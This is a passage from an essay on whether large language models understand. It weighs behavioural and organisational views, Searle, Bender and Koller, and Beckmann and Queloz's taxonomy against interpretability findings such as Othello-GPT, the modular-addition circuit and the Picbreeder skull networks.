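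On the organisational view, a system must also produce its behaviour in the right way. The standard argument for this uses Block's imagined machine, which looks up every reply. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, apply a similar idea to LLMs. They treat memorisation as the null hypothesis, the explanation to rule out first. But they also reject the argument that a model cannot have some mental capacity because it only predicts tokens or multiplies matrices. They call this the re-description fallacy, because the argument only restates what the model does and leaves out how its parts are organised.

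Millière and Buckner use three criteria to decide whether an activation represents something. Othello-GPT's activations for one square of the board can illustrate them:

- The activations must carry information about the square.
- They must influence the network's moves in a way that is relevant to the game.
- They must be able to misrepresent the square, for instance by marking a white disc as black, so that the network proposes a move that would be legal only if the disc were black.

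A successful probe establishes only the first criterion. Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples. The ripples carry information about the word, but nobody would say that the pond represents it. Testing the other criteria requires interventions, which is why this view gives interpretability such a large role.

A third group of philosophers and linguists thinks that neither behaviour nor internal organisation is enough for understanding. In 1980, John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese in a room with an English rulebook. People pass in Chinese questions, and he follows the rules to assemble replies that a native speaker would find good. He still understands no Chinese, and Searle concluded that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding. Critics replied that the whole system of man, rulebook and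 notes might understand. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head without learning what the symbols mean.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a narrower argument in 2020. They argued that meaning connects the form of language to something outside language, and that a system trained only on form has no way to learn this connection. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. It might manage small talk, but it could not help when an islander described an approaching bear and asked how to make a weapon from some sticks. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of the word "tickle". On this view, understanding the word means connecting it to a sensation and not just to other words.

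Discovering circuits in a model cannot refute Searle's argument, because the man in the room could carry out every step of any circuit. Such discoveries bear indirectly on Bender and Koller's argument. Othello-GPT recovered the state of a board from lists of moves, so the form of a sequence can reveal a good deal about the situation behind it. Bender and Koller could reply that nothing connects the network's board to a real one. Their argument applies less directly to current chatbots, many of which learn from pictures as well as text and from programs that a computer has run. On the organisational view, however, findings inside a model can settle whether it understands.

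### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz have developed a detailed version of the organisational view. They start from the idea, common in philosophy, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. They then distinguish three kinds of understanding:

| Kind | What the model connects | Mechanism | Main example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of the same thing or property | A feature | Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature |
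| State-of-the-world | Things and properties, as they happen to be related | Links between features, or a representation that is updated as things change | Othello-GPT's board |
| Principled | Many separate facts, through a rule that yields them all | A compact circuit | The network that adds modulo 113 |

Conceptual understanding requires a feature that responds to very different appearances of a thing, responds most strongly to that thing alone, and helps cause the model's successful behaviour. One feature meets the first requirement very well, responding to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in ":)" and to computer code that draws eyes. Without the second requirement, the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge might just represent bridges in general.

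Many philosophers also hold that having a concept requires being able to apply it wrongly, which requires a standard of correctness. Beckmann and Queloz cite an argument that training supplies this standard. On this argument, training preserves internal states that help prediction, much as evolution preserved hearts that pump blood. If a state was preserved because it tracks a particular bridge, for example, its function is to represent that bridge, and its activation for something else is an error.

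It is still hard to say exactly what a feature represents. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that researchers use "feature" both for a direction in a model's activations, which philosophers would call the vehicle of a representation, and for what that direction stands for, which they would call its content. Steering Claude with the Golden Gate Bridge feature shows that the direction affects the model's output, but the feature could represent the bridge itself or the topic of San Francisco's landmarks. Tests on carefully chosen texts and pictures can narrow the possibilities.

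State-of-the-world understanding includes knowing fixed facts, such as the bridge's location, which a model can store as a link between two features. It also includes tracking changes, as Othello-GPT does. A sceptic might object that one can also detect jet streams in a climate model that has no variable for them, yet nobody would say that the model understands them. Beckmann and Queloz reply that simple linear probes can read the board state from Othello-GPT's internal representation, and that changing this representation changes the model's moves.

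They also mapped the directions found by the probes onto a flat surface and got a layout resembling the board. They acknowledge that they did not test whether the network uses this layout, and that an earlier team had found a weaker version of it even in random projections of the moves. The interventions are therefore the best part of their reply. But the network seems to rely less on its board in the last few moves of a game, perhaps because simpler rules are enough by then.

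Principled understanding requires a circuit that gives the right answers for a whole class of cases, including new ones. The circuit for modular addition qualifies because it uses trigonometric identities to compute thousands of sums with one procedure, which also works for sums that were not in the network's training data. Induction heads work on any tokens, but they do not qualify because they copy patterns without representing how facts are related.

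The best evidence for principled understanding therefore comes from a tiny network that only does addition. Beckmann and Queloz also cite circuits in LLMs, but researchers have explained these less completely. They also distinguish using a principle learned in training from discovering one while solving a new problem. They thought LLMs were weak at discovering principles, partly because of how LLMs performed on puzzles with unfamiliar rules. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that this is no longer true in general, although we can't tell from the scores how it finds the rules.

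### Good mechanisms among shallow ones

Beckmann and Queloz describe an LLM as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorised passages and shallow rules to circuits that embody real principles. Many of these mechanisms work on the same problem in parallel, with little central control. Beckmann and Queloz do not conclude that LLMs understand as people do.

Merullo and colleagues separated weights that matter for many kinds of input from weights that matter for only a few. Removing the specialised weights made a model much worse at reciting texts and answering factual questions from memory, but it remained fairly good at logical reasoning and at answering questions about a text included in the prompt. Recitation and reasoning evidently depend on partly different weights.

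A worse mechanism can also override a better one. Researchers found a circuit in a language model that responds to the logical form of an argument, along with other mechanisms that respond to how plausible its statements are. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument that apples are institutions than a valid argument that apples are fruits. It had a mechanism for judging validity but did not consistently follow it. Beckmann and Queloz see this gap between competence and reliable performance as a reason for caution in trusting LLMs.

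### Stochastic parrots

In 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots". They argued that a model strings together pieces of language according to how often they appeared together in its training text, without any reference to meaning. Their argument combines a claim about how models produce text with a claim about meaning.

The simplest version of the claim about mechanism is that an LLM works like an n-gram model, a program that counts short sequences of words. It continues "The best pet is a" with "dog" if that was the most common continuation in its training text. Experiments inside models refute this version. A table of counts has no entry for a new string of random tokens, but induction heads can continue one when it repeats. Counting word sequences also wouldn't explain why Claude names Sacramento when researchers replace its features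 for Texas with features for California.

Training on text produced these circuits, so a defender could correctly call them "statistical patterns" too. But the claim would then no longer distinguish a model that counts words from one that works out an intermediate step. The claim about meaning doesn't depend on which circuits a model contains. If meaning requires contact with things outside language, a model trained only on text lacks it.

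### More than one way to understand

Mitchell and Krakauer set out both sides of this debate before most of the LLM experiments described above were done. They warn against trusting impressions from conversation, because people readily attribute understanding to anything that uses language. Researchers call this tendency the Eliza effect, after a simple 1960s chatbot that fooled some of its users.

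They also doubt that standard tests require understanding. In one test, BERT read a short argument and chose which of two statements was consistent with it. One argument said that felons should be allowed to vote and that someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. BERT had to choose between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and its negation. It did almost as well as people on the whole test. But another team found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer. When the team changed the data to remove these clues, BERT did no better than guessing.

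Mitchell and Krakauer argue that people understand through concepts, which are compact mental models of causes. People can learn these models from little data and use them to predict, explain and intervene. Their example is the history of astronomy, in which Ptolemy described the planets' paths with circles upon circles, Kepler replaced these with ellipses, and Newton explained the motion by gravity. The transformer that predicted orbits almost perfectly but gave nonsensical forces achieved, at best, something like what Ptolemy did.

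Mitchell and Krakauer leave open whether LLMs form concepts of this kind. If LLMs do not, a large enough system of correlations might still serve the same purpose, and it would then be odd to call the correlations "spurious" or the solutions "shortcuts". Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that such a system might have a new form of understanding, suited to problems with a lot of recorded knowledge. Human understanding would remain better suited to problems with little data and clear causes.

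The features and circuits that Beckmann and Queloz discuss only partly answer Mitchell and Krakauer's question about concepts. A feature that activates for a bridge in both words and pictures performs one function of a concept, but it does not show that the language model represents what would happen if someone cut the bridge's cables. Researchers looking for a causal model of the bridge would have to identify activations that represent the cables and the deck, change those for one, and check that the language model's predictions about the other change as they should.

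### Two networks that draw the same skull

The organisational view implies that two systems could behave identically while only one understands. Kumar, Clune and colleagues built two simple networks that come close to this case (*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, 2025). Each network draws a single picture of a skull. It takes a pixel's position, given as two coordinates and the distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Running it on every position produces the whole picture. The researchers could also draw each neuron's activity as a picture and see exactly how the network put the skull together.

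The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Users chose the pictures they liked from a set of 15, and the program produced altered versions of the networks that had generated them. This process produced a picture of a skull, although nobody was aiming for one. The researchers then took a network with the same structure, gave it random weights and trained it in the usual way to copy the skull. The two pictures look identical.

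The networks are very different inside. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to parts such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's patterns are irregular and become symmetric only in the final layer. When the researchers gradually changed one weight at a time in the Picbreeder network, the mouth opened or an eye winked, and the picture usually remained a skull. Similar changes to the trained network distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. The researchers chose typical examples that showed each network at its best, and published all the others.

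Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured, because separate parts do work that one shared part could do, and entangled, because parts that should be independent affect each other. They considered whether the disorder appeared only because they were looking at single neurons, but it remained when they examined combinations of neurons and changed the weights in random directions. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains in causal terms how two representations can match in everything we observe and still respond differently when we intervene.

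The researchers think the difference comes mainly from the order of learning. Picbreeder's users found symmetry long before they found the skull, so every later picture inherited it. Ordinary training aimed for the skull from the start, and nothing in the process favored finding symmetry first. In a 2011 study, Woolley and Kenneth Stanley, also a co-author of Kumar's, used Picbreeder's own algorithm to reach given pictures directly, and the networks needed more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that having a fixed target matters more than the choice of algorithm.

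Someone who holds the organisational view can say that only the Picbreeder network grasps the skull's symmetry. The behavioural view seems to imply that both networks understand the skull equally well, because they produce the same output for every input. But a defender of the behavioural view might count learning as behaviour. If the Picbreeder network could learn to draw a smiling skull from fewer examples, the two networks would then differ in behaviour. Kumar and colleagues expect such an advantage, though the results of changing single weights are only indirect evidence for it.

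### From skulls to language models

Kumar and colleagues suspect that LLMs are fractured too. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in each of three trials, but counted ten animals when asked about three chickens, two ducks and four geese. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but not chosen words in a sentence.

These examples are suggestive but few. GPT-4o's task with words was also harder in one way, because a model that tends to produce probable text is likely to correct the grammar of the whole sentence. The larger problem is that, as the skulls show, a network's behaviour may not reveal how it is organised, so mistakes like these can only hint at a fractured mechanism. GPT-4 counted the animals correctly, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it might have formed a shared procedure or just covered more cases separately.

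The evidence from inside LLMs is mixed. Kumar and colleagues cite the many local rules in Othello-GPT and the heuristics that Nikankin's team found for arithmetic. But Llama and Claude show a kind of reuse that the trained skull network lacks. Llama uses the same addition neurons for hours, days and months, and Claude uses the same last-digit features for sums and journal references.

The skull experiment is also unusual because the network learned only one picture, so a general concept of symmetry would not have helped it. An LLM learns from billions of related examples, and using the same parts for many of them saves space in its weights. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation, but they worry that fractures will remain wherever data is scarce, including at the frontiers of knowledge.

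*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues for a more optimistic position. It reports experiments in which transformers are trained to predict sequences from artificial sources made up of several parts, which a network might represent jointly or separately. For five independent parts with three states each, a joint representation of every combination would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while separate representations of the parts would vary in only 5 × (3 − 1) = 10. The paper hypothesizes that transformers tend to learn the separate form even when they have room for the joint one. If so, ordinary training can produce separate representations of independent things, at least when the data has such a clear structure. This concerns entanglement and does not show that a model will use one procedure wherever the same task arises.

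### Do heuristics count against understanding?

People use heuristics constantly. Most adults know by heart that 6 plus 9 is 15, and many judge a valid argument less favourably when its conclusion is absurd, as the model did with the apples. If any use of heuristics ruled out understanding, people would not understand arithmetic or logic either.

What a rule responds to matters more. BERT's overlap rule responds to shared words, which have little to do with whether one sentence implies another. Claude's last-digit rule responds to the last digits of the numbers, which always determine the last digit of their sum. Calling both rules "heuristics" hides this difference. The last-digit rule is incomplete by itself, but Claude combines it with an estimate of the sum's size.

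How a system handles its heuristics also matters to whether it understands. Beckmann and Queloz argue that people can notice when a shortcut fails, override it and look for a few principles that explain many facts. They find little evidence of such control in LLMs. Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59 fits this assessment, although people are often wrong about their own thinking too. Reasoning models may have some of this control because they can check and correct their written steps. Researchers would still have to show that the checking affects the answer.

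How researchers describe a mechanism can also affect whether it looks like a collection of unrelated heuristics. Williams and colleagues argue that there is no single correct way to divide a complex system into parts, and that the best level of description depends on what one wants to explain. For example, one of the two accounts of arithmetic in open models treats as separate rules what the other treats as parts of a wave. Researchers should therefore check whether the heuristics belong to a larger structure before concluding that a model has no general procedure.

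On the organisational view, a mechanism can count as understanding even if it does not resemble ours. Children do not learn to add by rotating points around five circles, but the method is mathematically sound, and Beckmann and Queloz treat it as their best case of principled understanding. If understanding required human methods, saying that a model does not understand addition would mean only that it adds differently from us, and we would learn nothing about how well its method works on new problems.

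### What each kind of evidence supports

The stories about Bob, Carla and their containers show how much we can conclude from each kind of evidence. Suppose a model nearly always answers correctly when asked what Carla believes.

| Evidence | Statement it supports |
|---|---|
| A test score alone | The model usually gives the right answer to questions like those in the test. |
| A score with varied tests | Its answers depend on who could see what, and the alternative explanations tested do not account for them. |
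| A score with a verified mechanism | In stories of this form, the model stores which character, container and drink belong together, and uses this information to answer. |

The score alone would not even show that the model takes account of what Carla can see. GPT-3.5's answer about Sam's bag of popcorn hardly changed when the bag was transparent. To support the statement about who could see what, researchers would have to change what the characters see, keep everything else as similar as possible, and vary the wording and the order of events.

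Prakash and colleagues provided evidence of the third kind for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. When they copied an activation between two stories, the model gave an answer that was wrong for both but that their account predicted, so it is reasonable to say that the model tracks what characters believe in these stories. This result does not show that the same mechanism works when a container is transparent, that no shallower mechanism ever overrides it, or that the model can work out what Carla will do because of her belief.

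People with different views of understanding would draw different conclusions from the same results. On the behavioural view, success on a wide enough range of tests could justify saying that the model understands what Carla believes. Someone who holds the organisational view would wait until the mechanism was known, and could then credit the model with something like Beckmann and Queloz's state-of-the-world understanding for stories of this kind. Searle would not accept any of this evidence as sufficient. Bender and Koller would want to know whether the model had learned from anything besides text, such as videos of people looking into containers.
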